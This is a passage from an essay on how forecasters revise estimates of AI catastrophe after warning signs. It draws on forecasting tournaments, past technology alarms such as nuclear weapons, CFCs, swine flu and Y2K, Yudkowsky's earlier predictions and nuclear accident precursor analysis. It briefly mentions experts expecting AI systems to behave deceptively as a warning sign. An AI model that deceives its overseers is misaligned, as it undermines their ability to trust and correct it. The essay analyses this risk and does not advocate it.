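That change is more than ten-thousandfold, far larger than any multiplier in the table. Most people have no feel for the difference between 1% and 0.0001%, so they rely on whatever scale the question provides. Superforecasters have more practice with small numbers, but many of their estimates here were at or below 0.1%, where almost nobody has had feedback. A rise from 0.1% to 0.3% could therefore come from new evidence or from a slightly different question form.

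### What happened to the estimates

The best-known baseline estimates come from the 2022 tournament, which asked superforecasters and experts for the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100, defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The median superforecaster said 2.13% and the median AI expert said 12%. For human extinction caused by AI, the medians were 0.38% and 3%.

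The institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys experts and superforecasters. Its superforecasters reportedly put the probability at 2.4% in 2026. If that figure is taken at face value, the superforecasters' estimate rose by about an eighth over four years of rapid AI progress and several alarming incidents.

The comparison is weak because the tournament and the panel had different participants and worded their questions differently. Smaller changes than these altered the answers in the other studies by enough that a difference of 0.27 points could easily have nothing to do with the news. The true change could also be larger than 0.27 points. The safest conclusion is that the superforecasters' estimates show no sign of the fivefold or tenfold rise that some worried observers would have expected.

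The panel's other answers give a rough idea of how large a rise would have been reasonable. The panel reportedly considered the risk about five times as high with rapid AI progress as with slow progress. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the superforecasters of 2022 thought rapid progress 20% likely and slow progress 80% likely. If later events had doubled the chance of rapid progress to 40%, their estimate of the risk should have risen from 2.13% to about 3.1%. A rise to 2.4% would mean that they now think rapid progress only about 26% likely.

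The forecasters had some reason to move further than that. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters were off by ten years on a thirteen-year forecast, which is a large surprise and points towards rapid progress. But success in a mathematics contest is only weak evidence about whether AI will kill a tenth of humanity, so the surprise doesn't by itself justify a large rise in that probability.

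The institute later scored the tournament's short-range forecasts and found no clear relationship between how accurate people had been and how high they put the long-range risks, so track records don't settle the disagreement about those risks. The experts came closer than the superforecasters on the mathematics medal, but that is a reason to prefer their 12% to the superforecasters' 2.13% only if the same skill produced both forecasts.

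### One person's new total

Group medians don't show why estimates changed, but the writer whose estimate rose from 3.38% to 17.42% published the calculation. In August 2026, the writer gave each stage of the argument a new probability. Together the stages gave 42.2%, up from 37.5% a year earlier, a modest rise by a factor of about 1.13.

The final figure rose more than fivefold because the writer also changed how they converted the stage total into a final estimate. A year earlier, the writer distrusted the calculation and set the final estimate at only about 9% of the stage total. With the new method, the writer set it at about 41%.

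We can separate the two changes by treating the discount as a simple proportion. If the writer had kept the old discount, the new stage probabilities would have raised the final figure from 3.38% to only 3.8%. If the writer had used the new method from the start, the original figure would have been 15.5%, and the year's events would have raised it to 17.4%. Either way, reassessing the stages accounts for a rise of about an eighth, and the change of method accounts for nearly all the rest.

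A change of method can still be a response to evidence, since seeing several stages of an argument come true is a reason to trust it more and discount it less. But the writer could have asked how much to trust the calculation a year earlier, and most of the answer wouldn't have depended on what happened during that year. The headline figure rose by 14 percentage points, about 33 times as much as it would have if the writer had updated the stage probabilities but kept the old discount.

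### Calibration or stubbornness

A forecaster who hardly moves after several alarming events may be well calibrated, meaning that things they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time, or may be ignoring the evidence. These can be hard to tell apart, especially when the starting estimate is low. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% can't, without contradicting themselves, expect more than a 10% chance that their estimate will ever rise above 1%. In most futures, then, a well-calibrated sceptic and a stubborn one will both still have low estimates in 2030.

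The superforecasters' earlier statements give some support to the more charitable explanation. Most of them had said that even a sign they considered fairly unlikely would multiply their estimate by no more than 1.5. The group then moved by an eighth after one sign appeared in a mild form, which is roughly consistent with what they had said. The experts should be judged just as charitably, since they had expected AI to behave deceptively and had said they would raise their estimates by only about a tenth.

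Forecasters who move as far as they said they would may still have chosen the wrong multiplier. Someone determined never to change their mind could write down a multiplier of 1 for every question and stick to it every time. To judge the multipliers, we would have to know how often the signs appear in futures that end in catastrophe and in futures that don't, and nobody has counted that.

A better clue comes from the seven superforecasters in *Conditional Trees* who estimated the probability of extinction twice, in July 2023 and early 2024. One went from 0.1% to 0.4% and another from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that events in between, or the exercise of thinking through the combinations, may have caused the change. By the 1 in x rule, at most about a quarter of people should raise their estimate fourfold, so two out of seven is close to the limit and not alarming.

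The other five gave exactly the same number as before. That is harder to explain as good calibration, because the months between the surveys brought plenty of news about AI, some of it encouraging and some not. A forecaster who weighed it all would probably have moved at least slightly. An identical figure suggests that they remembered their old answer or rounded to a familiar number. They may have been right not to move far, but the unchanged figures are no evidence that they reconsidered.

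A reader of the institute's summary of the 2023 project defended the sceptics on different grounds. The superforecasters had little to lose by admitting that the risk was 2% or 3%, whereas people who work on AI safety have reason to want their work to matter. If months of argument couldn't persuade a group with a good record and no stake in the answer, the reader thought, the argument probably wasn't good enough. The point has some merit, but superforecasters do have a reputation for caution to protect. The sceptics were also chosen because their estimates were low, so the project couldn't show how superforecasters in general would respond.

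To tell calibration from stubbornness, researchers would have to ask the same people the same question before and after a warning sign appears, and compare how far their forecasts moved with how far they had said they would. McCaslin and colleagues suggest doing this from 2030, as the deadlines for their questions pass. The Forecasting Research Institute also asks how much people should trust the 2100 forecasts of whichever side turns out to be right about 2030.

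The question about dangerous abilities shows how this could affect someone who hasn't taken a side. Suppose that person trusts the two groups equally and starts at about 12.5%, halfway between the sceptics' 0.1% and the concerned group's 25%. The concerned group thought there was a 25% chance that evaluators would find the abilities by the deadline, and the sceptics thought there was a 1% chance. If evaluators do find them, the undecided person should trust the concerned group 25 times as much as the sceptics and raise their estimate to about 24%. If they don't, the person should trust the sceptics slightly more and lower their estimate to about 10%.

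This assumes that getting one question about 2030 right shows that a group understands the risk in 2100, which may well be too generous. But it explains how a sign can matter a lot to an undecided person even though the median sceptic would raise their forecast by less than a point and the median concerned participant wouldn't change theirs. Each group has already decided which view of AI is right, while the undecided person can use the sign to choose between the two views.

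## How past technology warnings based on early signs turned out

People have long raised alarms about new technologies because of early signs, and many of those alarms are now old enough to judge, unlike forecasts about AI in 2100. These past alarms give a rough idea of which later stages of a predicted catastrophe tend not to happen after the first ones do, though they are harder to score than they look.

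### Four famous warnings

| Technology | Early sign | Scenario | What held or failed | What action did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Neutrons split uranium atoms (1938) | A chain reaction, a bomb and ruined cities | All of it held by 1945, but no war has ended civilisation | Helped to start the American bomb project |
| CFC gases | Chemists worked out that CFCs should destroy ozone (1974) | A thinner ozone layer and more skin cancer | Ozone loss held, and was worse than predicted over Antarctica | The 1987 treaty prevented most of the damage |
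| Recombinant DNA | Biologists joined genes from different species (early 1970s) | Altered bacteria escape and spread disease | The spread of disease failed | Probably made little difference |
| Self-replicating nanotechnology | A physicist moved single atoms (1989) | Tiny machines copy themselves out of control | Nobody has built such a machine | Very little, since there was nothing to control |

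In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard realised that if a neutron could split an atom and release two more neutrons, the reaction would sustain itself. He foresaw its use in bombs and assigned his patent on the idea to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. But for years he couldn't find an element that worked, and in December 1938 he told the Admiralty that the patent was no longer worth keeping. That month, chemists in Berlin found the first evidence that uranium atoms split.

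The physicist Leo Szilard later recalled that Enrico Fermi had put the chance of a chain reaction in uranium at about 10%. By March 1939 experiments had shown that splitting uranium releases extra neutrons, and in December 1942 Fermi's own team produced a chain reaction in Chicago. Because an atomic bomb required a chain reaction, the rule for a confirmed stage implies that anyone who had shared Fermi's estimate should by then have multiplied their probability of a bomb by ten. In 1939 Szilard had also drafted the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build such a bomb. The letter helped start the American bomb project, so the warning probably caused the bomb to be built sooner.

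CFCs were gases used in spray cans and refrigerators. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that they would drift up to the ozone layer, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. Most models predicted a slow loss of several per cent. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. No model had predicted this, because none included chemical reactions on the icy clouds of the polar winter. Before 1985 the decisive stage, a clear loss of ozone, was still unconfirmed even though it was already well under way.

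In 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to stop certain experiments that put foreign genes into bacteria. They feared that gut bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses, for example, might escape and infect people. The following year, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to restart most of the work with precautions matched to the danger. The American government turned these precautions into rules in 1976 but began relaxing them within a few years. Researchers have since done a great many such experiments without any known outbreak, partly because the laboratory bacteria survive poorly outside the lab. This case is a better test than most because the feared disease didn't appear even after the government removed most of the protection.

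In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler described "assemblers", machines that would build things atom by atom. He calculated that if one could copy itself every 1,000 seconds, there would be 68 billion after ten hours. Three years later, the IBM physicist Don Eigler spelled out his company's initials with 35 xenon atoms, moving them one at a time at a temperature near absolute zero. An assembler would have to work far faster, control chemical reactions and build a working copy of itself, which some chemists thought was impossible.

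Sceptics of the atomic bomb doubted that splitting uranium released enough neutrons to keep the reaction going, and physicists measured this directly in 1939. Sceptics of nanotechnology doubted that assemblers could work, which Eigler's experiment didn't test. He could have moved his atoms just as well if assemblers were impossible, so his success should have changed the probability of a nanotechnology disaster much less than the neutron measurements changed the probability of a bomb.

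### A count of false alarms

People remember these four cases because they are dramatic, so the cases are a poor basis for estimating how often early warnings prove right. Hansen and Tickner attempted a more systematic study in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in the European Environment Agency's 2013 volume *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*. The first volume, from 2001, covered only dangers that people ignored for too long. Its editors had asked industry for examples of needless precaution but received none they thought suitable.

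Hansen and Tickner looked for false alarms by searching the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and by interviewing experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 alleged cases. They counted a case as a genuine false alarm if regulators had acted against the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk didn't exist. Only four cases met both conditions.

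| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| Scientists still disagree or don't know | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

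The other three genuine false alarms were saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of American maize. Four out of 88 is 4.5%, but this isn't the share of all warnings that turn out to be false, because the list included only disputed warnings and the science was unsettled in 32 cases. Another 32 cases were classed as either real risks or genuine false alarms, and four of those (12.5%) were false alarms.

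The first condition also excludes some warnings that were plainly wrong. Large studies found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism, but the case doesn't count because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. Excluding it makes sense in a study of over-regulation, but an estimate of how often feared dangers are real would count it as a false alarm.

Critics think the review was also too quick to call risks real. The count first appeared in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). *Regulatory False Positives* (Cox, 2007) replied that the study had accepted weak evidence, such as deliberately cautious official assumptions and statistical associations that might not be causal. These standards could make even a non-existent risk look real, which might explain why the study found so few false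 alarms. A commentary published by Cambridge Network, a British business network, adds that "high confidence" was the reviewers' own judgement. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

Most of the 88 cases came from a handful of works, several of them by critics of regulation. These works probably leave out warnings that nobody disputes and alarms that faded before anyone wrote about them. The review is therefore decent evidence that many alleged false alarms were not false alarms, but weak evidence about how often warnings in general are false.

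### Twelve soldiers at Fort Dix

In the swine flu case, a small early sign led to a large mistake. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one died after a forced march. The strain resembled the one that caused the 1918–19 pandemic, which killed 40 to 50 million people.

Experts had several reasons to expect a pandemic. New strains usually appeared at low levels late in one flu season and spread widely in the next. One theory held that major epidemics came about every eleven years, and another that deadly strains returned after sixty or seventy years. Above all, every earlier new strain they knew of had caused a major epidemic. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole population.

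That last argument was weaker than it sounded, because doctors knew mostly about the flu strains that had spread. Before they could identify strains routinely, a new one that infected a few people and died out would probably have gone unnoticed. The likelihood ratio of an early outbreak was therefore smaller than it appeared from the record.

There was also some contrary evidence. British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, and only four became even mildly ill. One member of the official vaccine committee suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. The committee never properly discussed the idea, and some members privately thought distribution would take too long.

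About 40 million Americans had received the vaccine when officials stopped the programme in December. By then they had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal. The disease affected about one in every 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. The feared strain didn't reappear anywhere that winter.

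Hansen and Tickner doubt that the decision was clearly wrong, given what scientists believed and how many people might have died. Even a fairly small chance of a pandemic like the one in 1918 could justify preparing a vaccine. But officials could have prepared one without treating a pandemic as likely, and with a lower estimate they might have been more willing to wait for a second sign before vaccinating 40 million people.

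### How often technology forecasts come true

A catastrophe scenario usually starts with a forecast that some technology will arrive. Researchers have checked many such forecasts, but their results depend heavily on how they scored the forecasts.

| Study | Forecasts | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | About 300, on technology | The event happened close to the predicted date | 38–39% up to 10 years ahead, 14% beyond |
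| Mullins | 435, on technology, population, the economy and other subjects | The event happened close to the predicted date | 35% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81, on military technology | A working system existed by 2020 | 76%, with partial credit |

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, found that methods based on numerical data were best at predicting when something would happen, while expert judgement was best at predicting whether it would happen. Forecasts were too early about as often as they were too late, so a warning that a technology will arrive soon isn't necessarily premature.

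Open Philanthropy then commissioned a follow-up on forecasts made at least ten years ahead. Mullins (2018), *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, took 769 forecasts from 16 documents, most of them published in the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s. Mullins and her colleagues could establish the outcomes of 435. They allowed an error of 30% of the forecast's length, so a twenty-year forecast could be up to six years early or late. By this standard 152 succeeded, including 37% of those about technology and 18% of those about the economy. Unlike the earlier study, this one found no clear drop in accuracy as forecasts extended further ahead, although all of its forecasts were long-range.

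The far higher rate comes from Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They collected forecasts from the 1990s about the weapons of 2020, including some from a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each technology existed anywhere in the world. A prototype that had passed its tests counted as existing. A technology that arrived fifteen years early counted as a full success, but would have been a failure in Mullins's study. Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats, excluded vague statements, and didn't count important weapons that nobody had predicted.

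Their forecasts about information technology scored 87%, compared with 65% for those about weapons, vehicles and other physical equipment. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, found the same pattern in 100 forecasts from 1967. About 80% of those on computers and communication came true, but no more than half in any other field. This may be because the power and price of computers were already following steady trends.

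If a predicted information technology had an 87% chance of arriving, its arrival should multiply the estimated probability of any catastrophe that depends on it by only 1.15. If the chance were 65%, the multiplier would be 1.5. Past hit rates can't be applied directly to AI, which did better in some areas than superforecasters expected. But they suggest that the arrival of more powerful computer systems is one of the more predictable stages of an AI catastrophe, so it should raise the estimated risk less than people may feel it should.

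A technology's effects seem to be harder to predict than the technology itself. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared American predictions from those decades with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so, and technical experts did little better than anyone else. Predictions about effects were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology. That finding is the most relevant to a multi-stage warning, because the later stages of a catastrophe are mostly effects.

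None of these studies measured how often the later stages of a scenario follow the early ones, which would be the most useful figure here. To measure it, researchers would have to score whole scenarios stage by stage and know how confident the forecasters were. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* reports that forecasters rarely gave probabilities. It adds that a success rate means little unless we know how easy the questions were. For example, a 35% success rate would be excellent for predictions of unlikely events but terrible for predictions of near-certain ones.

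### Yudkowsky's earlier forecasts

People who find a warning hard to judge often judge the person giving it instead. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, did this in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), shortly after Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was so unlikely to survive advanced AI that it could only hope to "die with dignity". Garfinkel thought readers should give Yudkowsky's estimate no more weight than that of any other intelligent person who had thought about the subject for a long time.

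His clearest example concerns nanotechnology. In an essay last updated in 1999, when Yudkowsky was about 20, he expected nanotechnology to arrive suddenly and, by default, to wipe out humanity. He recalled a graph suggesting that people would be able to manipulate matter at the atomic scale by around 2035. But the graph was older than IBM's experiment with xenon atoms and some other recent experiments, which he took as a sign that nanotechnology was "just around the corner". He guessed it would arrive "no later than 2010".

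Yudkowsky read too much into a partial stage. The xenon atoms were good evidence that physicists could move atoms, but he used them to bring forward his forecast for a self-replicating technology by a quarter of a century. Fear of one danger also led him to hurry towards a dangerous technology, as it had Szilard. He thought someone was bound to misuse nanotechnology, so he hoped that superintelligent AI would come first. Garfinkel understands this to be a large part of why the institute that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was founded, and the institute at first tried to build such an AI.

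In 2001 Yudkowsky expected his small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers in a basement finding deep insights and using little computing power to create an AI that could improve itself. Progress has since depended on huge amounts of computing power and data, which fits Hanson's view better. But Hanson had also praised an AI project that now looks like a dead end.

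Garfinkel called his examples cherry-picked, which limits what they can prove. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes 30 predictions with 90% confidence in each has an 82% chance of getting at least two wrong, so anyone looking for two bad misses will probably find them. Garfinkel answers that these were not minor opinions, because Yudkowsky had built years of work on them. Reflecting later on the post, he said he should have either dropped his claim about how much weight to give Yudkowsky or defended it more fully. He still thought that Yudkowsky tends to make dramatic predictions with too much confidence.

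One defender compared the nanotechnology forecast to a silly high-school essay. Garfinkel replied that few people of that age decide that a technology will probably kill everyone within about ten years and then start an organisation to deal with it. He also thought the old prediction was strikingly similar to the current one about AI.

Another critic argued that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, and that people with cleaner records had mostly made no bold claims that could fail. He accepted that Yudkowsky was overconfident but thought readers should correct for that and still take his general view of AI very seriously, especially as many others had since moved towards it. Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky was original but didn't think this made his probabilities reliable. A third commenter gave an example of why the exact probability matters. Compared with a world where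 AI is harmless, preventing other causes of extinction is worth only a ten-thousandth as much if AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone, but more than half as much if the chance is below 50%.

Yudkowsky's failed forecasts are a reason to give less weight to his confidence and his dates, but they are not evidence that AI is safe. Someone who raised their probability of an AI catastrophe from 5% to 30% purely because they trusted him should move part of the way back, but his mistakes about nanotechnology are no reason to go below 5%.

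### Disasters that didn't happen

One sceptic in the 2023 forecasting project compared worry about AI to fear of the year 2000 computer bug. Many older programs stored years as two digits, so they might have read 2000 as 1900. Experts warned that banks, power grids and other systems could fail at midnight on December 31, 1999. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong.

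People still disagree about whether Y2K was a prevented disaster or a false alarm. After thorough repairs, a quiet New Year was very likely whether the original danger had been large or small. The quiet therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and provides almost no evidence about what would have happened without the repairs.

Italy and South Korea prepared later for the Y2K bug and spent much less than the United States, yet they had few serious problems. They were partly protected because they used some software that companies elsewhere had already fixed, and they may have relied less on old systems. The bug did cause harm in Sheffield, England, where a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and more than 150 of them received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome. The repairs probably prevented many costly failures, but the collapse that some people feared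 would have been unlikely even with much less work.

The same comparison helps with the earlier cases. When the American government relaxed its rules on recombinant DNA and no disease followed, that was evidence that the original danger had been small. With CFCs, the United States and a few other countries restricted spray cans in the late 1970s, but scientists still measured serious damage before the 1987 treaty, which showed that the danger was real. Even so, a 1994 book listed the destruction of the ozone layer as a false alarm, and ozone is also one of Hansen and Tickner's 88 cases. In a simulation that NASA scientists published in 2009, continued growth in CFC production destroyed two-thirds of the ozone layer by 2065.

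A successful warning can damage the forecaster's record, because people act on it and what it predicted doesn't happen. Forecasters can partly avoid this by giving two probabilities, one if people act and one if they don't, so that at least one applies to what people actually do.

People are also more likely to remember warnings that came true than warnings that didn't. Suppose ten out of 100 warnings come true, and people remember nine of those ten but only nine of the other 90. Half of the warnings they remember will have come true, although only a tenth of all the warnings did. If Szilard had been wrong about the chain reaction, few people today would know that he had patented one. Critics who collect failed warnings create the opposite bias, so the examples that either side picks can't show how often warnings come true.

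The problem is worse for human extinction, because nobody would be left to record that a warning had been right. Suppose ten technologies had each carried a 10% chance of extinction. Humanity would have had a 35% chance of surviving all ten, and any historian looking back would find ten failed warnings, just as if all the technologies had been harmless.

Philosophers disagree about how much people can learn about the risk of extinction from the fact that humanity has survived so far. Someone who was 90% sure in 1950 that humanity would be extinct by 2000 does seem to have learned something by the end of the century. But a perfect record of survival is clearly less reassuring when nobody would be alive to observe any other outcome. This problem doesn't apply to smaller disasters or to the early stages of a scenario, because people can survive those and count how often they happen.

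### When the same warning keeps failing

Even with a fair record, it isn't obvious what we can infer from a failed warning about the next one. Scott Alexander's essay on the "generalized anti-caution argument", the source of the earlier Ukraine example, is mainly about this problem. In its AI example, people warn that an AI trained with a certain amount of computing power might be dangerous, and it turns out to be safe. They repeat the warning for one trained with ten times as much, and again nothing happens. By the third warning, others conclude that these people are always wrong.

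Alexander argues that if a danger begins at some unknown point, sensible people will start to warn before that point, so all their warnings except the last will look like mistakes. A doctor who raises the dose of a new drug step by step should stay careful even if the first few doses did no harm. Similarly, people spread false rumours for years that Fidel Castro had died, but this was no reason to think he would never die.

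An example with invented numbers shows what we can learn from the failures. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI becomes catastrophic at one of the next ten increases in computing power, each equally likely, and a 50% chance that all ten are safe.

| Safe increases so far | Chance that any of the rest is catastrophic | Chance that the next one is |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 5% |
| Five | 33% | 6.7% |
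| Nine | 9.1% | 9.1% |

Each safe increase is evidence of safety, and the total risk falls from 50% to 9.1%. But the chance that the *next* increase is catastrophic almost doubles, because the danger, if there is one, must lie among fewer remaining increases. Sceptics can therefore be right that the warnings have become less credible, while worriers are also right that the next increase is more dangerous than the last.

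The result depends on assuming that any danger lies within those ten steps. If it could lie anywhere in the next thousand, ten safe steps would hardly change the total risk or the risk of the next step. If the danger doesn't exist, the warnings will always fail. Castro's case was easy because everyone knew from other evidence that he would die eventually. No such evidence exists for AI, so the comparison shows only that failed warnings are compatible with a real danger, not that the danger is more likely.

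As the Ukraine example showed, a warning that gives each step only a small chance of disaster loses little credibility when nothing happens. Alexander's argument is a much weaker defense of confident warnings. Suppose a theory gives the next AI system a 90% chance of causing a disaster, and we start with even odds between it and a theory that the system is safe. After one safe release, the probability of the alarming theory falls to 9%. If it made the same prediction about a second system that also proves safe, its probability falls to 1%. Yudkowsky's guess that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 lost credibility in this way, whereas a warning that it might arrive some day would have lost very little.

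## What fields that count precursors have measured

Most warnings about new technologies come one at a time, so it is hard to say how often a given sign leads to disaster. But nuclear engineers and seismologists have records of thousands of small failures and small earthquakes, which they use to estimate how often such events turn into something much worse. Psychologists have also tested how people react to near misses when nobody calculates the probabilities for them, and found that people often react wrongly.

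### From a broken part to a probability

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has studied precursors since 1979. A review committee had advised it the year before to learn more from operating records, and the accident at Three Mile Island made the advice urgent. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, points out that the NRC had an unusual advantage because the law already required plants to report every failure of a safety function. Inspectors work at each plant and penalties are severe, so plants report almost all such failures.

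The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the method. Reviewers read 100 to 200 reports a year and discard about 85% of them. For the rest, analysts use a computer model of the plant involved, which sets out possible accidents as a tree. Each branch is something that can work or fail, such as a pump, a valve or an operator's response, and has a probability of failure. The analysts set that probability to 100% for the failures that happened, leave the other branches at their usual values, and calculate the chance of damage to the reactor core.

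The table shows the calculation for one route through a simplified tree, with invented numbers. A plant loses its outside power supply, and one of its two emergency generators fails to start.

| Stage | Before the event | After the event |
|---|---|---|
| The plant loses outside power during the year | 4% | 100% |
| The first generator fails | 4% | 100% |
| The second generator fails too | 5% | 5% |
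| Operators can't restore power in time | 10% | 10% |
| Core damage by this route | 1 in 125,000 | 1 in 200 |

The two stages that happened had a joint probability of 1 in 625, so under the rule for a confirmed stage, this route becomes 625 times as likely.

In this example the second generator did start, or the core would have been in real danger. The analysts still give it a 5% chance of failing, because they count the failures that happened but give no credit for successes. Otherwise a lucky escape would make the plant look safe.

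When equipment is broken but nothing happens that requires it, the analysts calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) includes a faulty ventilation control at the Catawba plant in South Carolina, which affected an emergency generator for 274 days. The fault raised the chance of core damage by between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000.

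The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) usually calls a reactor event a precursor if the probability that it would lead to core damage was at least 1 in 1 million. The NRC calls a precursor important at 1 in 10,000 and significant at 1 in 1,000, and it reports significant precursors to Congress.

The most recent event to reach 1 in 1,000 was at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in early 2002 that leaking acid had eaten a deep hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin lining was left to hold back the cooling water. Other equipment was also in poor condition, so if the lid had burst, debris could have clogged the system for recirculating the spilled water, and the emergency pumps might have broken down. The NRC calculated that these faults together had raised the chance of core damage by 6 in 1,000. Although this was one of the worst precursors in the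 programme's records since the 1980s, the chance of avoiding core damage was still about 99.4%.

### The 1982 study and its critics

Minarick and Kukielka (1982), in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, used an early version of this method to estimate the whole industry's accident rate. They searched about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors. They then estimated the chance that each serious one would have led to severe core damage, added up these chances, and divided the total by the reactors' combined 432 years of operation. The result was between 1.7 and 4.5 accidents per 1,000 reactor-years.

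This was a shock because the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first full calculation of the risk from commercial plants, had put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. The new estimate was 34 to 90 times as high. A core can be severely damaged without melting, so the two figures aren't quite comparable, but that could explain only part of the gap.

The upper estimate implies about 1.9 accidents over the 432 reactor-years. Three Mile Island contributes one of these, because its core was damaged. On the NRC's current figures, a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama contributes another 0.4. A 1978 instrument failure at Rancho Seco in California contributes 0.3. Nearly 90% of the total comes from these three events, and the rest comes from the other 166 precursors.

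The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, reviewed the study and concluded that its estimate was thirty times too high. *Interim Research Information Letter 136 for the Accident Sequence Precursor Program* (Minogue, 1983) lists the institute's reasons. The institute argued that the study's accident trees were too general to reflect the equipment at real plants, and that the study gave operators too little credit for improvising. The institute also allowed for improvements plants had made since Three Mile Island.

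Minutes from the NRC's safety advisers, ACRS (1983), attribute the different failure rates mainly to judgements about repairs. Where the study assumed that operators couldn't fix a failed system in time, the institute often gave a 50%, 10% or 1% chance that it would stay broken. Changing two such judgements from 100% to 10% lowers the estimated probability of an accident by a factor of 100, so engineers who agreed about every recorded failure could still reach very different estimates of the risk.

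Both sides' figures had errors. The institute counted reactor-years up to 1982 but left out the precursors from the last few of those years, which made its rate too low. The study's team reread a tenth of the reports and found four precursors they had missed, which suggested that their first search had caught only about 83% of the precursors. In September 1977, a relief valve at Davis-Besse stuck open, much as one did at Three Mile Island eighteen months later. The team had also given this event a low probability, because the plant's report included too little information about the emergency cooling.

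The NRC now estimates that the 1977 event had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to core damage at that plant. This estimate leaves out what the event revealed about other reactors with similar valves and similarly trained operators, one of which had a partial meltdown within two years. The Hugging Face break-in likewise had almost no chance of destroying humanity that weekend. People who worry about it do so because of what it reveals about later AI systems, which a calculation for the event itself can't measure.

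### What later experience showed

Much of the dispute came from confusing how reactors had performed with how they would perform. Basin, Erdmann and colleagues (1983), in *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497*, argued that the study measured reactor performance in the 1970s and that nobody should use it to predict the future, because plants change their equipment and training after an accident. The institute had included some of those changes, so its figure was partly a forecast.

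It did rather well as a forecast. Dividing the study's range by thirty gives between 0.6 and 1.5 accidents per 10,000 reactor-years. According to Sattison, the precursors of 1980 and 1981 implied a rate of 1.6 per 10,000, down from 23 per 10,000 for the 1970s. Sattison warns against reading trends into the later reports, because the NRC kept changing its models and its rules for selecting events.

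The record since then provides another check. American commercial reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another case of severe core damage. The table shows how likely that record would be at four accident rates.

| Accident rate per reactor-year | Accidents expected in 4,000 reactor-years | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 in 1,000 (precursors of 1969–1979) | 9.2 | 0.01% |
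| 3 in 10,000 (average of plant risk studies by 1983) | 1.2 | 30% |
| 1.6 in 10,000 (precursors of 1980–1981) | 0.64 | 53% |
| 1 in 20,000 (Reactor Safety Study) | 0.2 | 82% |

The rate estimated for the 1970s may have been about right at the time, though it clearly didn't last. If the Reactor Safety Study's figure had been correct, the chance of at least one accident in the 432 reactor-years before 1980 would have been only 2%, and there was one. Improvements after Three Mile Island could account for much of the later fall in the rate.

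More than four decades without an accident is also too short a record to show which of the three lower rates is correct. That record is only 2.7 times as likely at the lowest of them as at 3 in 10,000, which is six times as high. The precursors help because they are far more common than accidents, though their probabilities depend on the same disputed trees.

Counting precursors without weighing them by risk would be misleading. Between 2015 and 2024 the NRC identified 74 precursors, the fewest in any ten-year period, and two of them accounted for about 65% of the total risk. If the risk from AI incidents is similarly concentrated, a careful study of the worst two could be more informative than a list of several dozen.

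Milder events are not always far more common. Corcoran's rule of thumb was that cases become about ten times as common with each step down in severity. Sattison's figures for 1987 to 1997 show 3 precursors with a probability above 1 in 1,000, then 58, 84 and 87 in the next three tenfold steps down. The screening removes many mild events, and Corcoran used different categories. Still, applying the tenfold rule to the 87 mildest events would have given an estimate of about one event in the second-highest group, which had 58.

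### Small earthquakes before large ones

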